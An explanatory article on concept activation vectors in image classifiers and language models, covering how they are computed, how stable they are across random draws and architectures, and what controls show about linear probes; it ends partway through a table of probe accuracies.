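# Concept activation vectors and whether different neural networks learn the same concepts

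## Layers, activations and concepts

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped" or "head". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs to describe the inside of an image classifier in everyday terms, although the network itself computes with pixels and long lists of numbers. CAVs raise two geometric questions. The first is whether a trained network really represents a concept as a direction. The second is whether networks with different architectures, meaning different choices and arrangements of layers, represent the same concepts at a similar depth between input and output. The central evidence on the second question is a 2023 comparison of three object detectors, which are networks that locate and name the things in a picture.

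### From an image to a vector

A neural network is a long calculation made of small units called neurons. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) explains that each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple fixed function. Neurons that work on the same inputs form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps, each meant to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers.

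Take one photograph and follow it through ResNet-50, an image classifier from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The photograph enters as a grid 224 pixels high and 224 wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which means that its layers work with filters. A filter is a small set of weights that slides over the grid and gives a high number wherever its pattern occurs. The output of one filter is a new grid, a channel. The first layer has 64 filters and moves each of them two pixels at a time, so 64 channels of 112 by 112 come out. Further in, the grid shrinks while the channels multiply: 1,024 channels of 14 by 14, then 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. At the end the network averages each channel down to one number and turns those 2,048 numbers into scores for 1,000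 classes. (Two papers that put the network to work on blood cells and on star clusters, *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) and *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), describe these stages.)

The activation of a layer is everything the layer produces for one input. Kim and colleagues write it as a vector, a single row of height × width × channels numbers. For the last block of ResNet-50, that is 7 × 7 × 2,048, or 100,352 numbers. Each photograph's activation is therefore a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions, called the layer's feature space. Researchers often average each channel over its 7 × 7 grid, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The shorter vector still records which patterns the filters detected, but not where they were in the image.

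*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vision transformer, which cuts the photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead of sliding filters across it. The network turns each patch into a vector and handles the vectors as a language model handles words. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch's vector draw on all the others, near or far. Every layer has the same number of patches, so the size of the grid doesn't show how deep a layer is.

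### Dividing lines and angles

Suppose a layer had only two neurons. Each image is then a point on paper. Put two striped images at (3, 1) and (4, 2) and two plain ones at (1, 3) and (2, 4). A linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and decides by the sign of the result:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b

With weights (1, −1) and b = 0, both striped images score 2 and both plain ones score −2. The boundary between them is the line a₁ = a₂, where the score is zero. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in more than three it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The weights, drawn as an arrow from the origin to (1, −1), are perpendicular to the boundary and point to the striped side. This arrow is the boundary's normal vector. In the original definition, a CAV is the normal vector of a hyperplane between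 the activations of images that show a concept and those of images that don't.

If the striped images were instead at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and the plain ones at (0, 2) and (2, 0), no straight line could separate them, only a curved or broken one. A network could encode the difference between striped and plain this way, and a linear classifier would fail to detect it.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

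cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The arrows (1, −1) and (3, −3) have a similarity of 1 because they point the same way, and their lengths don't affect the result. The similarity is 0 for (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are perpendicular, and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues used this measure to rank images of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three images were of pinstripes.

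In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, and their cosine similarity is rarely more than 0.05 from zero. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, even though two arrows drawn on paper with that similarity would look poorly aligned.

The arrow (1, 0) runs along the first neuron's axis, and its similarity to (1, −1) is 0.71. A single neuron can represent a concept that lies along its axis, but a concept that lies between the axes is represented by a combination of neurons and can't be read cleanly from any one of them.

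### A concept as a set of examples

Kim and colleagues define a concept, such as "striped", by a set of example images. For "curly", one might collect images of hairstyles and curly textures. In some of their experiments, 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough. The concept need not be one of the classes the network was trained to recognize, and the person choosing the images needs little knowledge of machine learning. *FastCAV* (2025) still describes a concept by a set of user-defined images, and *ConEx* (2026) also builds its vectors from example images.

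Freiesleben distinguishes two ways to define a concept. An extensional definition identifies the things the concept applies to, as when someone explains "metro" by listing every metro system. An intensional definition gives conditions, such as having a stem, growing roots and being made of wood for "tree". A set of example pictures is extensional, but it includes only some of the things the concept applies to and doesn't specify which shared property matters. Freiesleben points out that if the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the vector may stand for "orange" rather than "basketball".

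Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat a CAV as a random vector whose distribution depends on both the images that show the concept and those that do not. They warn that the CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept images, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily.

A CAV can depend strongly on the pictures used to compute it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took one network trained to recognise scenes and two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, that both carry labels for the same 32 concepts. For each concept, they computed one CAV from each collection. The vectors separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well, averaging over 85% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same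 concept was 0.078, an angle of about 85 degrees. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the collections explains the difference, since dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. A low cosine does not prove that the two vectors track different things, because a space with many dimensions has room for many hyperplanes that separate the same images. It does mean that a "dog direction" is specific to the dog pictures and the contrasting pictures used to find it.

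Example sets also leave out how concepts relate to one another. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) starts from a richer theory by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which "cat" has a non-arbitrary relation to "ears" and "whiskers". A set of cat pictures shows ears and whiskers but not that relation. And people can only collect examples of concepts they already have. Freiesleben thinks networks probably also rely on regularities that people do not use, such as certain textures, and nobody can supply example pictures of those.

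### From single neurons to combinations

Early searches for concepts inside networks mostly examined one neuron at a time. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this search systematic for convolutional networks, where they treated each filter and its channel as one unit. They combined several labelled image collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts from colours and textures to object parts, objects and scenes. Many of these concepts are outlined pixel by pixel in the images. They ran the images through a network and kept, for each channel, only the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared those places with the outlines of each concept, dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area covered by either. If this ratio (intersection over union) exceeded 0.04, they counted the channel as a detector for the concept.

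In AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, the first two layers mostly detected colours and textures, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. This is an early form of the claim that each concept appears at a characteristic depth in a network.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, since earlier work had found no difference. They randomly rotated the feature space of the 256-channel fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which replaced each channel with a random combination of channels. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, since a following layer can undo it exactly. So training had aligned some concepts with individual channels, but the network's ability to classify did not depend on that alignment. A linear classifier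 can separate the same images before and after the rotation, so it can still find a concept's direction when the rotation has removed the single-neuron detector.

The number of distinct detectors also differed between architectures. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. These counts include only concepts that align with a single channel, so a network with fewer detectors may still represent as many concepts overall, with some encoded across several channels.

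Later critics found these matches weak. Freiesleben calls the threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples shown reached a ratio of only about 0.3. In ResNet, up to 37 channels matched "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with one dataset and a horse detector with the other.

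Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. A probe combines the activations of all the neurons it receives and does not affect the network. On ResNet-50, they tested how well each layer's activations predict the 1,000 classes the network was trained on. The error on held-out images fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.51 at the last block with a 14 by 14 grid and 0.31 at the final block.

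Part of that fall may come from later probes having more numbers to work with. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over its grid before training the probes, so the probe at the input received three numbers and the probe at the end received 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that each have 1,024 channels, so something about the arrangement of the activations improved there.

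Information about the image becomes easier to extract with a flat boundary in deeper layers, and a probe's success measures this ease. The amount of information cannot grow, because each layer computes only from the previous layer's output, so it can lose information about the image but never add any. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the network's own classes, but they pointed out that one could fit a probe to any other label. Researchers now do this routinely with language models. For example, *LPASS* (2025) describes probes placed after each layer to predict a simple property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

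Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, combined the two approaches. They kept the Broden concepts but replaced the best single filter with a learned weighting of all the filters in a layer. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts needed to make sense of a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share channels. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, the combination did as well as or better than the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts at detecting whether the concept occurs in an image, and for 75.7% at outlining it. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or very small objects. For most categories, about 50 of the 256 filters were enough to reach full accuracy on detection. Some filters were also shared between concepts, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

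Since each concept now had a vector of weights, Fong and Vedaldi could measure angles between concepts. They found that the direction for "dog" depended on the classifier's task, even within the same layer of the same network. When the task was to outline the dog in a picture, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). When the task was to tell whether a picture contained a dog, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), presumably because pictures of dogs usually show those too.

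Fong and Vedaldi also took a first step towards comparing networks. The cosine between a vector from AlexNet and one from VGG is meaningless because channels with the same number in the two networks are unrelated. So they computed the similarities among 501 concepts within each of 11 networks and compared the resulting tables. For detecting whether a concept is present, the tables from two networks trained without human labels, one on tracking and one on sound, differed markedly from the rest. All the vectors came from the networks' last convolutional layers, so the study did not examine the effect of depth.

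## How a concept activation vector is computed

### The original procedure

Kim and colleagues' method doesn't need a large labelled collection like the one Fong and Vedaldi used. Computing the vector for "striped" in the last block of ResNet-50 takes four steps.

1. Collect positive examples, say 30 photographs of striped things, and negative examples, say 30 photographs picked at random from the network's training images.
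2. Run all 60 photographs through the trained network and record the layer's activation for each. This gives a table with 60 rows and 100,352 columns. The network's own weights stay as they are.
3. Train a linear classifier on the table to tell the striped rows from the random ones.
4. Take the classifier's weights, pointing towards the striped side, and divide them by their length. The resulting unit vector is the CAV.

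By default, the original software trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) in step 3. An SVM looks for the weights w and the constant b that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) + λ|w|²

Here aᵢ is the activation of photograph i, and tᵢ is +1 for a striped photograph and −1 for a random one. A photograph adds nothing to the sum if it is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so the boundary's position depends on the photographs near it. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ controls how strongly. Logistic regression, the other common choice, has a smooth penalty to which every photograph contributes a little.

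The negative examples can be related concepts instead of random images. To find a direction for stripes among textures, Kim and colleagues also train the classifier on striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones. The resulting vector separates stripes from dots and meshes rather than from everything else.

The procedure returns a vector even when given two sets of random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its measured effect on the network's output is consistent across runs.

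### A worked example with two neurons

A classifier's weights may not point in the direction that activations move when stripes appear. An example with two neurons shows why. Let z be +1 for a striped picture and −1 for a plain one. Neuron 1 outputs z + d and neuron 2 outputs d, where d is a distractor unrelated to stripes, such as the picture's brightness. Suppose d can be −2, 0 or 2, and each value is as common in striped pictures as in plain ones.

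| | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped (z = +1) | (−1, −2) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Plain (z = −1) | (−3, −2) | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) |

Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 equals z, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) scores every striped picture 1 and every plain picture −1. No other direction leaves a wider gap between the two groups. The difference between the two group means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). This direction is 45 degrees from the classifier's, a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

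Neuron 2 carries no information about stripes, but its weight in the classifier is as large as neuron 1's because the classifier uses it to cancel the brightness. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that a neuron responds to stripes.

The mean difference makes a poor classifier here. With the boundary halfway between the means, it misclassifies two of the six pictures, the dark striped one at (−1, −2) and the bright plain one at (1, 2). But it describes the effect of stripes correctly. Replacing a plain picture with a striped one of the same brightness moves the activation by exactly (2, 0). A step of (1, −1) would both raise z by 2 and lower the brightness by 1.

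Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding and encoding directions of a concept. They start from an older model in which an activation is a sum of a signal and a distractor:

x = αs + βd

In this formula, s is the encoding direction, which is how the network represents the concept in the activation, and α is how much of the concept is present. The distractor has direction d and amount β. A decoding direction w recovers α if w · s = 1 and w · d = 0, because w · x then equals α. In the example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1), and w = (1, −1) meets both conditions. The encoding direction can also be computed from the values of α that w produces. Each of its components is the covariance of one neuron's activation with α, divided by the variance of α. In the example, this gives 1 for neuron 1 and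 0 for neuron 2.

The decoding direction is the right vector for finding where in a picture there is sky or a boat. Testing how the network's output would change if there were more sky requires moving the activation along the encoding direction.

### The difference of class means

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought this distinction to CAVs from neuroimaging, where researchers had run into the same trouble with classifiers trained on brain recordings. They call the classifier's weights a filter and the encoding direction a pattern, and their vector is the Pattern-CAV. The two come from opposite regressions. A filter predicts the label from the activations:

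minimise |t − Ah − b|² + λ|h|²

where A is the table of activations, t the column of labels and h the vector sought. A pattern predicts the activations from the label:

minimise |A − thᵀ − b|²

The second problem separates into one regression per neuron, and each solution is the covariance between the neuron's activation and the label, divided by the label's variance. With labels of +1 and −1, this equals half the difference between the neuron's average activation on concept pictures and its average on the others. The Pattern-CAV therefore points in the same direction as the difference between the class means.

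A filter's second weakness is that it depends on the scale of each neuron's values. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the values on the concept's axis by 1,000 and left the distractor's axis unchanged. A neuron whose values are 1,000 times larger needs a weight 1,000 times smaller to have the same effect on the score, so the classifier's direction turned away from the concept and towards the distractor. Rescaling all neurons to a common range before training helps, but researchers often skip this step.

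To run a test on real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts they could add and remove. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated images of artificial birds whose class is defined by a single part, such as the wing or beak. For each picture, they computed the activation with and without the concept and treated the difference as the true direction. The Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three collections, but the SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

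The comparison favors the Pattern-CAV, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. A more independent test is whether the vector helps repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV for the timestamp and measured how much of the network's evidence still came from the stamped area of the picture. The Pattern-CAV had an advantage, but its size varied a great deal between networks. In VGG16, the share of evidence from the stamped area fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the Pattern-CAV and only to 0.55 with the SVM's vector. The share barely changed in the other two networks, falling from 0.30 to 0.28 in ResNet18 and from 0.55 to 0.52 in EfficientNet-B0. In ResNet18, the Pattern-CAV raised accuracy on stamped pictures to 0.73, against 0.59 for the SVM's vector, but accuracy on clean pictures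 dropped from 0.84 to 0.76.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's vector for tasks that depend on detecting a concept. One such task is training a second, simpler classifier on each picture's readings along many CAVs.

The mean difference matches the encoding direction only if the distractor is independent of the concept. Suppose the striped pictures in the example were also brighter, with d averaging 1 in them and 0 in the plain ones. The mean difference would become (3, 1), which includes some brightness, while (1, −1) would still recover z exactly. In general, though, this kind of coincidence can also affect a classifier's vector, since the classifier can use brightness if it helps separate the two sets.

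### The same vector, faster

*FastCAV* computes the CAV as the mean of the concept activations minus the mean of all activations, concept and random together, scaled to unit length. The overall mean lies on the straight line between the two class means, so the CAV points in the same direction as the concept mean minus the random mean. With 60 pictures in each set, it is half as long as that difference before scaling. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) present the two formulas as separate methods, but both give the same direction.

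*FastCAV* also explains when a classifier would find the same direction as the difference of means. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the classes, which turns the vector away from directions in which the activations are noisy. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and unrelated between neurons, this correction leaves the direction unchanged. The argument extends to the SVM through an older theorem that an SVM finds the linear discriminant of its support vectors, the examples that fix its boundary. When a layer has far more dimensions than there are pictures, most pictures become support vectors, so the SVM and linear discriminant analysis use nearly the same data. The assumption about noise fails in the two-neuron example because brightness changes both neurons' activations together.

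The assumption seems to hold fairly well in real networks, though far from exactly. *FastCAV* tested eight image networks with 60 concept pictures from Broden and 60 random pictures from ImageNet, which these networks were trained on. In the seven networks where the SVM finished in time, the average cosine similarity between the FastCAV vector and the SVM's was 0.81 to 0.90, an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. In the eighth, the SVM computations would have taken more than four days. The two methods were about equally accurate at telling concept pictures from random ones. In ResNet-50, for example, FastCAV scored 0.89 and the SVM 0.87. The SVM was ahead only in ConvNeXt-XXL, with 0.93 against 0.90. FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average. In EVA-02-L/14, a large vision transformer, it computed one vector in 6 seconds instead of 5 minutes.

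This speed matters when comparing concepts across many layers. *FastCAV*, for example, follows texture concepts through the training of a ResNet-50, using 100 random sets for each concept after every pass through the training images. Early and middle layers were more likely to learn textures than late ones. The paper ranks the concepts in each of the network's four blocks by how early and how accurately their vectors could separate the pictures. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

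### Flattened and pooled vectors

The original procedure produces a flattened CAV, with one weight for every channel at every position in the grid. If researchers first average each channel over the grid, they get a pooled CAV, with one weight per channel.

A flattened vector can represent a concept that depends on place, such as sky at the top of the picture. But it has separate weights for each position, so stripes at the left edge provide no evidence about the weights for the right edge, and a few dozen pictures cannot cover every position in every channel. A pooled vector represents stripes the same way wherever they appear, but it averages a small object together with everything around it.

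Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested six convolutional networks, three of them object detectors (YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three image classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0). They picked ten layers in each detector and seven in each classifier, spread evenly over the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. For the classifiers, the concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots from Broden. For the detectors, the concepts were legs, heads and torsos, and the researchers made each picture by pasting one to five cut-outs of a body part onto a background of random noise.

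Each concept had 100 pictures, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and the negatives were pictures of the other concepts. Mikriukov and colleagues computed every CAV 15 times from different starting conditions and scored the results by a product:

stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the average F1 score on the test pictures, a measure of correct detection that runs from 0 to 1. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors. A vector has low stability if it classifies badly or if its direction changes with each run. Besides flattened and pooled vectors, the study included a third kind that averages over the channels and keeps the positions. The table gives the highest stability for each kind in any layer.

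| Network | Pooled (one weight per channel) | One weight per position | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
| ResNet50 | 0.900 | 0.581 | 0.689 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.876 | 0.474 | 0.752 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.816 |

Pooled vectors performed best overall in every network. Flattened vectors did worse mainly because they were inconsistent. In ResNet50 they separated the concepts best in all seven layers, but vectors from two runs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 to 0.75. The gap in consistency was widest near the input. In the first tested layer of YOLOv5s, the average similarity was 0.977 for pooled vectors and 0.346 for flattened ones. Vectors with one weight per position had the lowest separability, which supports the view that a convolutional network encodes a concept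 in the combination of its channels.

The number of training pictures also mattered. Mikriukov and colleagues compared 20, 40, 60 and 80 per concept and found that 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They advise at least 40 to 60 in one passage and 60 in another. *FastCAV* also recommends at least 60, based on a separate test with three networks.

The highest stability was similar across architectures but occurred at different depths. For pooled vectors, it peaked in the sixth of the ten tested layers in YOLOv5s and SSD, and in the ninth in Faster R-CNN. The peak locates a concept only roughly, because neighboring layers can have almost the same stability. SSD scored 0.905 in its fifth layer and 0.909 in its sixth.

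### How much a new random draw changes the vector

Two people with the same network and the same striped pictures will get different CAVs if they draw different random photographs. A CAV computed as the difference of means changes a little with every draw because the mean of the random pictures changes. A CAV computed with an SVM is more sensitive to the draw. Many hyperplanes can separate the same pictures in a space with 100,000 dimensions, and the one an SVM finds depends on which pictures lie near the boundary.

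*FastCAV* measured how much a concept's vector changes with the choice of random pictures. Across 30 different draws of 60 random pictures, the average similarity between two SVM vectors for the same concept was between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the network. For the mean-based vectors, it was between 0.60 and 0.83. In ResNet-50, a new draw changed the SVM's vector more (a similarity of 0.40) than switching to the mean-based method did (0.84). Some of the variation in the SVM's vectors comes from the software, which trains the SVM in small steps that involve chance.

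How many random pictures would be enough? Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out the answer mathematically. They hold the concept pictures fixed, let the number N of random pictures grow, and define the variance of a CAV as the sum of the variances of all its coordinates. For the difference of means, this variance follows from a textbook rule about averages:

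variance = tr(Σ)/N

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the neurons over random pictures. If a neuron's output has a variance of 4, its average over 100 random pictures has a variance of 0.04, and over 1,000 it is 0.004. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many pictures.

Logistic regression has no such simple formula, and a proof for this case is the main theoretical result of Wenkmann and Garreau. They show that √N(β_N − β∞) approaches a normal distribution with a fixed spread, where β_N is the weights after training with N random pictures and β∞ is their limit as N grows. The distance between β_N and β∞ therefore shrinks like 1/√N, and the variance like 1/N. The proof assumes that this limit exists and that the random pictures surround the mean of the concept pictures, so that some lie beyond that mean in every direction.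 Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for SVMs.

The theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit, so they also ran experiments with N between 10 and 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs from different random draws, and they repeated this ten times. The networks included ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for images, a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models, and two models that combine images and text. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all of them. Its size at a given N depended on the layer, the training settings and the scaling of the activations, so a number of examples that is enough for one layer may be too small for another.

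The rule also gives a sense of what the similarities in *FastCAV* mean. For a difference of means with fixed concept pictures, the expected similarity between two draws is about

m²/(m² + tr(Σ)/N)

where m is the length of the vector that the draws settle on as N grows. With 60 random pictures, ResNet-50 had a similarity of 0.82. By this formula, 600 pictures would raise it to about 0.98. That is only rough arithmetic, because 0.82 is an average over many concepts and layers, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between draws would vanish with a larger set of random pictures, which cost almost nothing to collect.

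Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise anyone who needs a steady direction to use the difference of means and as many random pictures as their computing resources allow. Splitting the random pictures into several sets and computing a CAV from each makes each vector vary more. If 2,000 pictures are split into ten sets of 200, each vector has about ten times the variance of one computed from all 2,000. Wenkmann and Garreau still recommend several runs for the TCAV score, which measures a concept's effect on the network's output, but Schnoor and colleagues disagree.

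Using more random pictures reduces only one source of variation. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept pictures as a random sample too. For the difference of means, this adds a second term to the variance, equal to the spread of the concept pictures divided by their number. With 30 striped photographs and a million random ones, almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the striped photographs.

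### Directions found without labels

All the methods so far start from a concept that someone has chosen. Others first look for directions in the activations and interpret them afterwards. One of these, Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), uses non-negative matrix factorisation.

ICE takes the activations of many images and arranges them in a table A, with a row for each position in the grid of each image and a column for each channel. In the last block of ResNet-50, 100 images give 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. Many convolutional networks set negative outputs to zero, so the table has no negative entries. The factorisation approximates it by the product of two smaller tables, which may not have negative entries either:

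A ≈ SP

Each row of P is a direction with one weight per channel, and each row of S gives the strength of each direction at one position. The researcher chooses the number of directions, and the algorithm adjusts S and P until the product SP is close to A.

For example, three positions might have the activations (2, 4, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 3). All three are weighted sums of two directions, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first position contains the first direction with strength 2, the second contains the second direction with strength 3, and the third contains both, with strengths 1 and 3. Because the directions and strengths can't be negative, directions can't cancel each other out, which tends to produce parts that occur in many images. For each image, a direction's strengths in S form a heatmap of where it is active.

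This calculation produces a numbered list of unnamed directions with heatmaps, so somebody has to look at the marked regions and decide whether they have anything in common. Mikriukov and colleagues obtained their concepts for legs, heads and torsos this way. They applied ICE to three layers of YOLOv5s, using pictures of people, and extracted ten directions from each layer. They inspected all 30 by eye and kept three. Some of the others were duplicates, since heads and legs appeared in more than one layer.

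They then used the cut-outs from those three directions to test all three detectors. This may have biased the comparison of depths, because some of the cut-outs came from the sixth tested layer of YOLOv5s, the layer where its pooled vectors were most stable. Body parts that stood out in that layer were likely to be easy to separate there.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn encoding and decoding directions together from unlabelled images, assuming that any small patch of an image contains only a few concepts. They then use Network Dissection to name each decoding direction by matching it to concepts annotated in labelled images, instead of having a person name it by inspection. In simulated data, where the true directions are known, the method recovers them. In real networks, its directions often score substantially higher on interpretability measures than those from non-negative matrix factorisation.

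A direction's name still depends on the annotations, just as one neuron matched pool tables in one collection and horses in another. If a direction marks something the annotators never outlined, it will get the nearest available label or none. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that this may count against methods that work without labels.

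## When a concept counts as linearly encoded

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, so having one for "striped" is no evidence that the layer encodes stripes. The evidence comes from how well a linear probe separates striped pictures from plain ones when tested on pictures outside its training set. The usual argument is that if the probe succeeds, the layer must hold the information in linear form, and the network must have put it in that form because a linear probe is too simple to do so.

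### Why a perfect fit to the training pictures proves nothing

Take 100 photographs and record their activations in the last block of ResNet-50. Flip a coin for each photograph and label it +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A linear classifier can reproduce the coin flips without a single error. To see why, put the activations in a table A with 100 rows and 100,352 columns, put the labels in a column t, and look for weights w that satisfy

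Aw = t

This is a system of 100 equations with 100,352 unknowns. It has a solution as long as no row of A is a weighted sum of the others, and with real photographs a row practically never is. One solution is w = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹t. Since t can be any column of labels, a solution exists for all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling the photographs. An SVM that perfectly separates 50 striped training photographs from 50 plain ones would therefore also have perfectly separated the same 100 photographs into two groups if they had been labelled at random.

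Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a hyperplane can separate. For n points in general position in d dimensions (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space), the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. Four points on paper have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give opposite corners the same label. A hyperplane can separate every labelling when n is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them when n = 2(d + 1). Averaging each channel over its grid therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the remaining 2,048 dimensions, every labelling of up to 2,049 pictures is still separable.

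### What the controls rule out

Held-out pictures are a real test. A hyperplane fitted to coin-flip labels will get about half of them right, because the new flips are independent of the old ones. The test needs enough pictures, though. On 40 pictures, half of them striped, random guessing gets 26 or more right about one time in 25, so an accuracy of 65% is weak evidence.

A probe can also beat chance reliably and still make many mistakes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Reizinger and colleagues on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear decoders predicted attributes such as an object's size or position from the second-to-last layer significantly better than chance. This shows that the layer contains some linearly decodable information about the attributes, but not that a probe can predict them dependably.

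High held-out accuracy doesn't show how much of a probe's success is due to the network. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with several controls on linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open language models. For each concept, a separate language model wrote pairs of short passages on the same sentence template, one with the concept and one without. The probed network turns each passage into one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and the main probes use the last token's vector. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the ambition probe was trained on about 8,300 passages and correctly classified 91% of held-out passages at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Even with that many points, Cover's formula implies that a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions could perfectly separate about one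 in eight random labellings.

One control is to train the probe on shuffled labels and test it on the true ones. This shows the accuracy the probe reaches when its training labels carry no information about the concept, which may be well above 50% if one class is more common than the other. Abdelwahab and colleagues got about 50% in every layer of every model. They got the same result with the true labels and activations for random input tokens. The probe's accuracy with the real labels and activations therefore depends on the activations and on how they match the labels.

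These results can't rule out that the probes learn the concepts on their own instead of finding them in the network, although Abdelwahab and colleagues also take them to show this. A probe powerful enough to work out ambition from the bare words would also drop to 50% after training on shuffled labels, because those labels no longer match the test. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control, which gives each word a random label and keeps it in the test, so a probe that can memorise words does well. A trustworthy probe should do much better on the real property than on the random one.

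Limiting the size of the probe addresses this worry more directly. Abdelwahab and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept only the first 20, 40 or 80. A linear probe on 20 numbers has only 20 weights, so it can't memorise thousands of passages. The table gives the accuracy for ambition in percent.

| Network | Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | All weights |
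|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| | 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| | 32 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 63 | 73 | 81 | 84 |
| | 15 | 77 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| | 26 | 74 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 65 | 67 | 74 | 69 |
| | 15 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
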